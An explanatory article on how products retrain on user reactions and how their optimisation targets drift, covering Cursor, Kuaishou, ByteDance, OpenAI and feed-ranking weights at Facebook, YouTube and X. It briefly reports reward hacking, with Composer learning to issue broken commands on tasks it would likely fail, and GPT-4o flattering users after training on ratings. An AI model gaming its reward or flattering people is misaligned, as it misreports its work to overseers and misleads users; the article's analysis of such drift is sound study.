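# Products that keep retraining on user reactions, and how what they optimize drifts

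## How products learn from user reactions, and three ways their target can drift

Companies that run video feeds, chatbots and coding assistants record how people react to the product and use the records to train its next version. People's reactions to that version then shape the one after it. This cycle is called a retraining loop. Some companies complete it several times a day, others a few times a year.

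Training adjusts a product to increase a number that its designers choose. Designers want things that server logs rarely record, such as code that works or an evening the user doesn't regret, so they use a measurable substitute, called a proxy, such as clicks, minutes watched or thumbs-ups. If a system trained for hundreds of rounds to maximize its proxy gradually stops doing what its designers intended, its target has drifted.

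### Once round the loop

Cursor makes a code editor with AI built in. The editor's Tab feature suggests what a programmer might do next, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains the feature on those key presses.

The loop starts when the model shows the user something, and the product then logs what the user does. A model in this role is a policy, the rule a system uses to choose what to show or say. Tab's policy can also choose to show nothing. Any logged behaviour used in training is a reaction signal. For Tab, the signal is whether the user accepted or rejected a suggestion. In other products, it can be a click, a "like" or a reply.

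Logging user reactions takes more engineering than one might expect. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in which one queue carries users' actions and another carries the data the system had about the user and the item when it chose the item. A program joins the two using a key unique to each request. Reactions can come late, since a shopper may buy something days after seeing it, so the system keeps unmatched records on disk. Users ignore far more items than they click, so the engineers train on only a sample of the ignored items and correct the model's predictions for the imbalance afterwards.

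The next step is labeling, in which staff write a formula that turns each reaction into a number, the reward. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Staff can assign 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds 0.25. A policy that maximizes this reward will show nothing below the threshold, although nobody wrote a threshold into the model. Cursor's real formula also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

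Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model varies its choices at random, and training makes those that earned high reward more likely and the others less likely. Cursor's method is mathematically valid only for on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. A single update therefore makes the existing data out of date, and the only way to collect more is to release the new version to users. This makes release part of the training method, which explains much of the hurry to release new versions.

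The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports the effect of training a recommender on reactions to its own choices. It compares two versions of OneRec, a recommender built by Kuaishou, a Chinese video company whose apps have 400 million daily users. Both versions were trained on how long people played each video. The first learned only from videos that Kuaishou's older system had chosen. On the main app, it raised watch time by 1.1% over the previous OneRec but cut comments by 5.0% and the number of videos viewed by 0.9%. The second learned partly from OneRec's own choices, which by then made up a quarter of traffic, and it raised watch time by 0.6%, comments by 6.4% and the number of videos viewed by 0.7%.

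Some companies train a reward model to predict users' reactions or preferences, then use its predictions as the training score. This lets them score outputs no user has seen. OneRec's first version relied entirely on a reward model for its reinforcement learning. Generating and scoring extra recommendations took so much computing power that the team limited it to 1% of users. The team also worried that the policy would exploit quirks in the reward model, which was one reason to bring in real reactions.

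Each new version is checked before release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this step for Composer, Cursor's larger model, which carries out whole coding tasks. Cursor runs each new version through a set of coding tests and releases it only if nothing has become significantly worse. Many companies also run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. The comparison is less clean when each version trains on data the other produced. In Composer's case, code written by the improved version stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

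Tab's results show how much the choice of metric matters. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted the ones it made at a 28% higher rate. Assuming people used the editor as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. Nearly all of the gain came from interrupting users less often, which the formula rewarded and which, in this case, Cursor also wanted.

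### How fast real systems go round

ByteDance was already updating a system by the minute in 2022. The system represented each user and item as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and used a neural network to combine them. Engineers pushed changed embeddings to the live service every minute or so, but replaced the network only once a day because it changed slowly and the models ran to several terabytes. Liu and colleagues name BytePlus Recommend, not TikTok's feed, as the product that used the system, so their paper is weak evidence about TikTok.

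Liu and colleagues updated the model quickly because doing so improved its predictions. In a simulation on a public dataset of advertising clicks, they scored each model by AUC, the chance (here in percent) that it ranks a random clicked item above a random unclicked one. The average rose from 79.66 with updates every five hours to 79.80 with updates every half hour, compared with about 79.4 with no updates. A live test on one advertising model showed a far larger gain, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days. They do not explain the gap between the two results. Both results concern how well the model predicts clicks, not whether anyone was better off for clicking.

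Cursor's retraining loops take hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. A Composer cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from user sessions. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, still described this in the present tense in December 2026.

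Chatbots change more slowly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in the year after its launch in May 2024. For each update, OpenAI did new training on a mixture of reward signals, then ran offline tests, hands-on trials by staff, safety checks and a small A/B test. Updates later became more frequent. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes to the everyday model on 10 February, 3 March, 16 March and 28 May 2026. On 5 May, the company also replaced that model, which had hundreds of millions of regular users according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). GPT-6 followed on 7 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. These dates show how often OpenAI released updates but reveal little about the training behind them. Of the four changes listed in the *Model Release Notes*, only the 3 March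 entry mentions user feedback. Meta updated its character chatbots at a similar pace, releasing eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026).

### Changing the model for everyone, or for one person

A product can adapt to a user without any retraining, as ChatGPT does through its memory. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user who once mentioned liking Thai food may get a Thai suggestion when asking about lunch. The app adds that detail to the question, and the weights shared by all users don't change. A temporary chat may draw on a person's memories even while OpenAI keeps that chat out of training, according to *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. If users leave the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on, however, OpenAI may train on both their chats and their saved memories, according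 to *Your Year with ChatGPT*.

In feeds, the distinction between training a shared model and personalizing it for one user is less clear. A user's embedding in a system like ByteDance's is a trained weight in the shared model, but it mostly affects what that one person sees. A company can also change everyone's experience without training. In January 2026, OpenAI changed the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through its system prompt, the standing written instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Drift in what a retraining loop optimizes mainly involves the shared weights, because that is where one group's reactions change what everyone else gets.

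### Why companies train on reactions

Most makers of language models train on fixed datasets or pay people to label outputs, as Jackson and colleagues point out in their account of Tab. But user reactions are a by-product of running the service, so a company with millions of users gets new labels every day at no extra charge, on exactly the tasks people bring.

The other main reason is that people are hard to simulate. Coding models learn mostly in simulated environments, which can reproduce a computer very closely but are much worse at reproducing a programmer who gives vague instructions and loses patience. Training on live sessions removes that source of error, which is Jackson and colleagues' main argument for Composer's loop. Feeds have their own reason, which is that users' interests change quickly. ByteDance's engineers call this "concept drift", meaning change in the data a model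 has to predict, not drift in the system's target.

User reactions are a noisy training signal. Even with on-policy data, Composer needs large batches before training shows any progress.

### Three kinds of drift

Imagine a video app whose designers want people to feel afterward that their evening's viewing was time well spent. They cannot log that feeling, so the app ranks videos by predicted minutes watched. In January they survey a panel of viewers and find that the longer people watched, the more satisfied they were, so the choice looks reasonable. By December the panel's satisfaction has dropped. If minutes had never gone with satisfaction, the problem would be a bad proxy from the start rather than drift. The following three invented histories could each explain the drop.

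**Target revision** is drift that occurs when people change the signals in the target or the weights on them, whether or not they have good reasons. In April, managers worry that too few people comment, so staff add predicted comments to the score and count one comment as heavily as ten minutes of viewing. Videos that start arguments then move up the feed. The optimization works as well as before, but staff have changed its target.

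In **proxy failure**, the score stays the same, but optimization breaks its link with what the designers wanted. All year, the score is minutes watched. At first, the policy gains minutes by finding videos that people enjoy. After months of retraining, those gains run out, and the policy shifts towards videos that promise a revelation and hold it back for nine minutes. Minutes keep rising while satisfaction falls. Proxy failure includes reward hacking, which means raising the score by means that do not deliver what it was meant to measure. For instance, Cursor left cases with broken commands out of Composer's training, so Composer at one point learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

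**Source shift** means that the people or the content supplying the signal have changed, partly because of the system. The score stays the same, and for any given viewer more minutes still mean more satisfaction, about as reliably as in January. But in spring a rival app closes and its heavy late-night viewers move over. They supply most of the minutes, so training fits the feed to them. Some occasional viewers find less to like and leave, which shifts the logs further toward the heavy viewers, and creators upload more of what the ranking favours. The January panel now gets a feed trained largely on other people's viewing. The app had no control over the rival's closure, but its own ranking contributed to the departures and the new uploads.

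Each round of training pushes up the average of a score *S* across a pool *D* of viewers and available videos. The developers hope this also raises *W*, the outcome they want. Target revision changes *S*, and source shift changes *D*. Proxy failure can happen even when both stay fixed, because the policy selects more and more narrowly from the same pool and picks cases where *S* is high but *W* is not.

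### Telling them apart

The panel's unhappiness is the same in all three histories, so it can't identify the cause, and neither can a rising score. The easiest thing to check is the record of the scoring formula. If staff changed the formula, they can retrain a copy of the model on the same recent logs with January's formula and show the result to some of the panel. If satisfaction recovers, the revision caused the problem.

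If the formula never changed, the designers can compare similar viewers who were offered similar videos across successive releases. If minutes watched rise within such a group while satisfaction falls, that suggests proxy failure. Meta saw something similar when one chatbot release scored unusually high on its reward model but the depth of people's engagement, which Meta was trying to increase, fell by 2.9%. If minutes and satisfaction still move together within each group but the mix of groups has changed, that suggests source shift. In that case, reweighting December's logs to match January's mix before retraining should bring back roughly January's feed. The match can't be exact because reweighting doesn't recover the reactions of people who have left altogether, so someone would have to ask them directly.

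Real cases can combine the three kinds of drift. In April 2025 OpenAI revised GPT-4o's target by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its rewards. Those ratings were also a flawed proxy, because they sometimes favoured agreeable answers over good ones. To work out what happened in such a case, a team needs old versions of the formula, logs that show who reacted to what, and a measure of the real aim that has been kept out of the score. That measure is easy to lose. If the video app's staff respond to the bad survey by training on survey answers, they revise the target again and need another way to find out whether people's evenings were well spent.

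## Turning reactions into a score to maximize

A feed has to put thousands of posts in order for each user. A broad aim such as keeping people entertained can't settle which of two posts goes first, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains. Companies therefore split the aim into reactions they can predict. For each user and post, a model estimates the probability of a like, a comment, a share and so on. Staff choose a weight for each reaction, and the post's score is the sum of every weight times its predicted probability:

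score = *w*(like) × *p*(like) + *w*(comment) × *p*(comment) + …

Ordering posts by a score like this is called engagement-based ranking. Twitter's April 2023 formula covered ten kinds of reaction, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose a user's feed has room for one more post. A friend's holiday photo has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a comment. A complaint about parking has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a comment. If a like counts 1 and a comment counts 5, the complaint scores 0.29 and the photo scores 0.20. If both count 1, the photo scores 0.12 and the complaint scores 0.09. The complaint ranks higher whenever a comment counts more than twice as much as a like.

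The predictions are the same in both cases, so staff can reverse the order by changing one number, without retraining. The change still affects the next round of training, because the logs then fill with reactions to complaints about parking.

### Facebook pays for comments

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented the change as good for people's well-being and expected them to spend less time on the site. In the Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found from internal documents that Facebook was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares during 2017.

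The new points system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and thirty for a "significant" comment, which could be a long, angry one. It then multiplied these points according to how closely the people were connected.

Facebook's researchers soon reported that misinformation and hostile posts were unusually common among reshared material. They also heard from political parties in Europe, including one in Poland whose social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. The team was judging its own behaviour and reasons, but it had no obvious motive to exaggerate how negative it had become. After staff revised the target, comments had turned out to be a poor proxy for closeness, and the people supplying the content had adapted to the new score.

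In 2019 Facebook staff stopped boosting posts that the model expected to be reshared in long chains, but only for civic and health topics. By 2020 the company was protecting its proxy metric, "meaningful social interactions", for its own sake. An internal note from that year recorded that Zuckerberg would not extend the change more broadly if it reduced the metric by a material amount.

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, used the same leaked documents to trace how Facebook weighted the angry reaction. From 2017, a year before the announcement, Facebook's ranking had treated every emoji reaction as worth five likes, on the theory that a stronger response meant a more engaging post. Its data scientists later found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic political posts. Facebook cut all the emoji to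 four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020, and in September 2020 it set anger to zero. The data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. If that's right, the extra anger had done little to keep users active.

### YouTube changes its mind about watching

YouTube's early recommendation system optimized for clicks. Cristos Goodrow, then the engineer in charge of recommendations, gives the company's account in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). Clicks measured whether a title and thumbnail attracted viewers, but people who clicked on promised match highlights sometimes found a man in his bedroom talking about the match. YouTube could see the problem in its logs because these viewers left within seconds. It added watch time to its recommendations in 2012 and kept the change even though views immediately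 fell by 20%.

Watch time also had a flaw, because it counted minutes equally whether or not viewers thought them well spent. Goodrow mentions staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. So YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few people answer surveys, so engineers trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

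Each of these changes to the target was probably an improvement, but Goodrow gives no figures on whether satisfaction rose. The survey answers also passed through another model before they affected anyone's feed.

### X edits its weights in public

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code. The 2023 release weighted likes at 0.5, replies at 13.5, and replies that the post's author engaged with at 75, according to Partridge (2026), in *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026*. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned at the time, in *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, that companies tend to adjust such weights often. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to keep the published code current, but Social Media Today reported in January 2026 that X hadn't done so.

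X published a new system that month, based on the design of the Grok language model. By X's description, the final score was still a weighted combination of predicted reactions. Musk called the algorithm "dumb" but said people could at least watch the company struggle to improve it. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the code left out too much to be useful.

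X published the working weights for user reactions on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). A like was still worth 0.5, while a reply was now worth 5, copying a link 20 and reporting a post −234. X said it wanted people to judge for themselves whether the system was fair, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*.

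*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code made with the help of AI, shows that the weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will do something, regardless of how many people have already done it. Some users were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If X predicts a 1-in-10,000 chance that a viewer will report a post, the penalty is 0.0234, which a like probability of about 5% would offset. An action that almost nobody takes also needs a large weight to affect the score at all, so a weight only partly reflects what staff care about. This makes it hard to interpret the fall in a reply's weight from 27 times that of a like to 10 times, because X had also replaced the model that makes the predictions.

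A revision in the August code counts a predicted reply to an original post as 20 instead of 5 if the viewer and the poster follow each other. The bonus does little for a friend's post that the viewer is unlikely to answer, so staff seem to have wanted conversation between people who know each other, much as Facebook did in 2018. According to Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, X had also begun to favour replies from people a user already follows in July.

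The weights kept changing through the autumn. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick tracked the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 around the start of December. The first two changes each increased the penalty by exactly 10%, which looks like someone adjusting the weight and watching what happens.

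Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, so the series alone doesn't show that the feed became steadily harsher on unwanted posts. Over the same months, the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79. It rose by 29% relative to a report or a reply between mutual followers, whose weights didn't change.

Authors had adapted too. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X, a labelled post gets no points for the corresponding predictions. Mick could not confirm that this was live, because one switch isn't in the public code.

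In October Musk announced work on better predictions of how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end. X did not explain the rollout or how much these predictions would count, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Making a prediction more accurate without changing its weight does not change what the system optimizes. In August each predicted second of viewing added 0.004 to a post's score, so it took 125 seconds to equal a like predicted with certainty.

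Published weights record what staff asked the system to pursue. They can't show whether anyone preferred the feed that came out.

### Two selves with one thumb

All three companies had found people reacting to things they didn't want more of. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model how this happens even when a company cares only about its users' happiness. In their example, a party guest finishes a bowl of potato chips, and the host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants a refill or wants the bowl taken away.

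The model treats each user as two decision-makers, an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the item on the screen appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability *p*, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*; once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it knows about the impulsive self.

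Let an item be worth *v* on average to the reflective self while it still wants more, and let the time spent on each item be worth 1 elsewhere. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, the impulsive self drags the user through another *p*/(1 − *p*). The average value of a visit is therefore

(*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*).

Take *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, so that the user really wants ten items, and let the company's content become steadily better at hooking the impulsive self:

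| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self | Average items per visit | Value of a visit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 if the user came | −4, so the user stays away |

A company that tracks session length sees it rise 40% between the first row and the third, and then loses the user. This is the model's explanation for heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts. A company that relied on A/B tests of session length would approve every step but the last.

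Better content could produce the same average session length of 14 items. If nothing hooks the impulsive self but the content is rich enough that the reflective self wants 14 items, the visit is worth 7 instead of 1. Kleinberg and colleagues note that longer sessions are therefore sometimes a good sign, and that a platform should keep supplying the content people value on reflection.

The numbers in the table are illustrative, and real people don't divide neatly in two, but the model does show that good intentions aren't enough. If a company treats every reaction as an expression of what the user wants, retraining can cause proxy failure by pushing *p* upward with the score unchanged, even if nobody wishes the user harm.

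### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested for this gap on Twitter. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person and covered the page so that nobody read them early. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed both sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it. They scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

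Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings). But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. In the preprint by Milli and colleagues, 62% of the algorithm's political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%.

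Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. So on politics, the ranking did better on what it was optimized for but worse on what users said they wanted. The effect is modest, and it comes from a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The study also measured the gap between reactions and stated wishes at only one moment, so it can't show whether retraining had widened it.

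The feed may have been unusual that month. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data for 376 of the participants, matched by politics. Musk's account appeared in 94 of their chronological feeds and 179 of their ranked ones. Accounts that he replied to or retweeted gained more reach, as did accounts that posted more agitating material. These are correlations, but they make it risky to blame everything on the weighted score.

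For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They had a language model label the basic values, such as tradition or caring, that each post expressed, then correlated these with the values each user said they held, on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, at 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted ran slightly against them, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

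Likes and reposts went to posts that fitted people's values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly toward posts that ran against theirs (−0.07), and for Republicans' replies the match was close to zero (0.06). People often reply to argue, and if a heavily weighted signal partly records arguments, the system learns to show more posts that people will argue with. That would explain the pattern, but Epstein and colleagues say they haven't tested it causally. They also had little data, with only 961 reactions from 149 people, and 6.8% of those reactions were replies. Their figure for X's weighting of replies, up to 27 times a like, comes from the 2023 code.

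### Why companies still count reactions

Companies reply that asking people has its own problems. Surveys cost money and interrupt people, and most users never answer one, so surveys give a model far less data than clicks do. Those who do answer may differ from other users, or may say what they think sounds good. And people often don't use what they say they want. When Netflix dropped its five-star ratings in 2017, its product chief Todd Yellin told Variety that subscribers gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often.

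When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by stated preference, the feed became less angry, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It still had about as much hostility toward that side as before. A feed built on stated preferences could therefore be calmer but more one-sided.

The Netflix example is weaker than it looks, however. In the two-selves model, a subscriber who rates documentaries highly but watches silly films might be overstating his taste for documentaries or giving in to impulse when he picks the films. Viewing records can't show which, because the dispute is over whether viewing reveals what he wants, so someone would have to ask him the next morning how he feels about what he watched.

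At a workshop cited by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict survey answers and use the predictions in their rankings, although reactions still dominate. The experts also agreed that using these predictions can improve retention, meaning how many users keep coming back. That gives companies a commercial reason to ask people what they want, but retention is also a measure of behavior, so companies that use surveys to improve it are still judging the answers by what users do.

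## Training on data the system itself produced

A feed's logs contain reactions only to posts that the feed showed. If it never shows a user posts about sailing, the user can't click on them, and the next round of training gets no evidence of whether the user is interested in sailing. Researchers call this exposure bias. It also affects items that the system shows but puts where few people look. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes a web search experiment, run through a browser extension, in which consistently ranking the top result lower diverted as much as 66% of its traffic.

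A click depends on both the user's interest and the system's earlier decision to offer the item. A system that retrains on clicks as if they measured only interest therefore learns partly from its own past choices. This can cause source shift, because the system chooses which content its training signal comes from.

### How early luck locks in

Suppose a feed carries two topics. Topic A pleases a user 50% of the time and topic B pleases her 60% of the time. The system doesn't know this, so it shows her each topic five times. By luck, A pleases her three times and B only twice. The worse topic comes out ahead in about 26% of such trials.

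A system that always shows the current leader now shows A. As reactions come in, A's average falls from 0.6 towards its true rate of 0.5. But 0.5 is still above B's 0.4, and B's average can't recover, because it changes only when the system shows B.

The system will try B again only if A's average drops below 0.4. Three misses in a row would be enough, since they would take A to 3 out of 8, or 0.375. If A's running average is treated as a random walk, the chance that it ever drops below 0.4 is about 35%, and if it does, it will probably do so early. In the other 65% of cases the user never sees B again, however long the system runs. More data doesn't help, because it only improves the estimate of A, the worse topic.

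### What exploration costs

The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing something other than the leader. Suppose the system picks a topic at random for 10% of its showings, so that B gets 5% of all showings. If B performs at its true rate, five more showings bring it to 5 out of 10, level with A, after about 100 showings in all. Once B leads, the user likes 59.5% of what the feed shows, compared with 60% if it showed only B and 50% when it showed only A.

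The loss is only half a percentage point because both topics in this example are decent. In a catalogue of a million videos, most random picks would suit almost nobody. If random picks please the user 10% of the time and the leader does so 60% of the time, giving random picks a tenth of showings lowers the share that please the user by five percentage points. Users also see the worse picks now, while the benefit comes later and goes partly to other people. A company that judges its feed by this week's watch time therefore has a reason to explore too little.

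Engineers can spend fewer showings on exploration by favoring items whose appeal is still uncertain. An upper confidence bound (UCB) method adds a bonus to each item's average score, with larger bonuses for items the system has shown fewer times. Thompson sampling randomly draws an estimate of each item's score from the range that is plausible given its record, then shows the item with the highest estimate. Both methods would be far more likely to retry topic B after five showings than a topic that had failed five thousand times.

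There is some evidence from a live product that a shared model learns from exploration. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analyses a test on a recommender with millions of users. Some countries got a version that boosted recently published content, while others kept the old version. Among the countries that kept the old version, those whose viewing had overlapped more with the boosted countries engaged more with the content boosted elsewhere. Reactions in the boosted countries probably changed which new items the model recommended in the others. The overlap was not randomized, though, so similar tastes could explain some of the pattern.

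### Simulated users who grow alike

Lock-in affects one user's feed. With many users, the system also learns about each person from others it classifies as similar, which can reinforce the classification. If it classifies two users as similar, it shows them the same items. They choose from those items, so their logs look more alike at the next round of training.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this process with communities of 100 users. Each user has fixed tastes, picks one item at every step and never picks the same item twice. Before choosing an item, users can see on average 98% of its value to them. They also favour items near the top of the list, giving the second item 57% of the weight of the first. Ten new items arrive at each step, and the system mixes them at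 random into everyone's recommendations.

Chaney and colleagues compared four common types of recommender with one that recommends at random and an ideal one that knows every user's tastes. The four types rank items by overall popularity, by their attributes, by what a user's social contacts chose, or by patterns in everyone's choices (matrix factorization). In one set of runs, each system trained once, after 50 steps of random recommendations. In the other set, each system trained after ten steps and then again at each of the remaining 90.

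To measure how alike two users had become, the researchers divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Two people with ten items each and five in common score 5/15, or 0.33. People with the same tastes should end up with some of the same items, so the researchers compared each pair's score with its score under the ideal recommender.

When the simulated systems were trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the effect faded. With repeated training, their choices became more alike than the ideal under every system except the random one, and the gap kept growing without a matching increase in how much users liked what they chose. This difference is the simulation's clearest evidence that retraining, rather than recommendation in general, causes the problem. The users who got the least value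 tended to be those whose choices had converged most on their nearest neighbour's.

*T-RECS* (2021) describes an independent rerun of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, built from the published description without the original code. The rerun used 400 trials for each system instead of ten, and homogenization was again much greater under repeated training. A coding error or a lucky random seed is therefore unlikely to explain the original result. But the rerun kept the same simulated users, so it can't show that real people behave like them.

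The simulation's most important assumption is that people's tastes stay fixed. The narrowing therefore comes entirely from what the systems offer, and a better recommender could in principle undo it.

### When tastes move as well

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) makes the opposite assumption. In its model, a user's interest in an item is a number that can rise or fall without limit. At 0 she clicks half the time, and at 1 she clicks 73% of the time. Each time the system shows her an item, her interest in it rises by a small amount δ if she clicks and falls by δ if she doesn't.

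If δ = 0.01 and interest is 1, clicks outnumber non-clicks, so interest rises by 0.0046 per showing on average. At −1 it falls by the same amount. Wherever interest starts, it tends to move further from the middle. Jiang and colleagues call interest "degenerate" if it eventually gets arbitrarily far from where it began. They proved that this happens under mild conditions for an item the system keeps showing. Roughly, it's enough that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below. If the steps are also limited in size and the average drift away from the middle doesn't shrink to zero, interest eventually passes any given distance from where it began and stays beyond it.

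They then simulated five systems, each of which chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. In this model, better prediction makes the problem worse. The system that drove the user's interests to extremes fastest knew which items had the largest δ and always showed those. It also got the most clicks in the long run. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests was second fastest, followed by Thompson sampling, UCB and random recommendations.

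The claim by Jiang and colleagues that interest in every item moves to an extreme is too strong. They drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01. For the half of items with a negative δ, a click reduces interest, and the rule pulls interest back towards the middle. This has little effect on the main result, because every system except the random one soon concentrated on the five items with the strongest positive reinforcement.

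Exploration does not always slow the drift toward extreme interests. When Jiang and colleagues added a little randomness to the system with perfect knowledge, interests became extreme faster, because the random picks uncovered items that were more habit-forming than the existing favourites. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed the drift. A steady supply of new items worked better, because the system didn't have to show any one of them forever. UCB, which always tries unseen items first, nearly stopped the drift even when the pool grew more and more slowly. Thompson sampling needed the pool to grow at a constant rate, and interests still became extreme under the two systems with perfect knowledge.

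Whether to worry about this depends on how real tastes respond to exposure. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) use a similar model, in which people's tastes move towards content they like. They find that repeating almost any mildly liked item eventually earns near-perfect ratings. They also cite evidence that people get bored with repetitive recommendations, which would have the opposite effect. Simulations can show what follows from either assumption, but not which one describes a given user.

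### Newer simulations and a live test

Two recent simulation studies replaced some of their invented data with records of real purchases. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) started from Amazon customers' histories and found that the loop broadened what individuals bought while concentrating total demand on fewer items. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of Amazon data (1,021 customers after filtering) and listening records from 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They varied how often simulated people accepted a recommendation and retrained the recommender at regular intervals.

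At the end of the simulation, people who accepted more recommendations had more varied purchases, which agrees with the 2025 result. But when Barlacchi and colleagues held the acceptance rate constant and followed people over time, individual variety fell under every recommender they tried. Comparing heavy and light users at one moment can therefore give the wrong impression of how the variety of their purchases is changing.

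It's less clear that the recommender causes the fall in variety. The acceptance rate mainly affected the level of variety and had little effect on how it then declined, which would be odd if recommendations were driving the decline. When the simulated people choose for themselves, 40% of the items they consider are ones they have often chosen before, and another 40% are current bestsellers. People who choose this way might narrow their choices even without a recommender.

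*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports an A/B test on real readers of a news site. Readers who got personalized recommendations saw and clicked on less popular articles, on average, than readers who got the site's existing recommendations, and the effect was stronger among more active readers. This counts against the idea that personalization always pushes everyone towards the same few popular items. However, the existing system weighted popularity heavily, which made it a weak baseline. Chaney and colleagues had found that ranking by popularity made users more alike than any other method. The test also measured short-term effects, while the simulations model many rounds of retraining.

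Other live experiments, reviewed by Barlacchi and colleagues, had conflicting results. Some found that recommendations widen individual choice while concentrating demand, and others found that they narrow what people listen to. Most evidence that repeated retraining steadily narrows people's choices still comes from simulations.

### When retraining settles down

Engineers often treat a model that has stopped changing as finished. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out what it means for a model to stop changing when it affects its own data. They call a prediction "performative" if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it predicts she will default makes her more likely to default.

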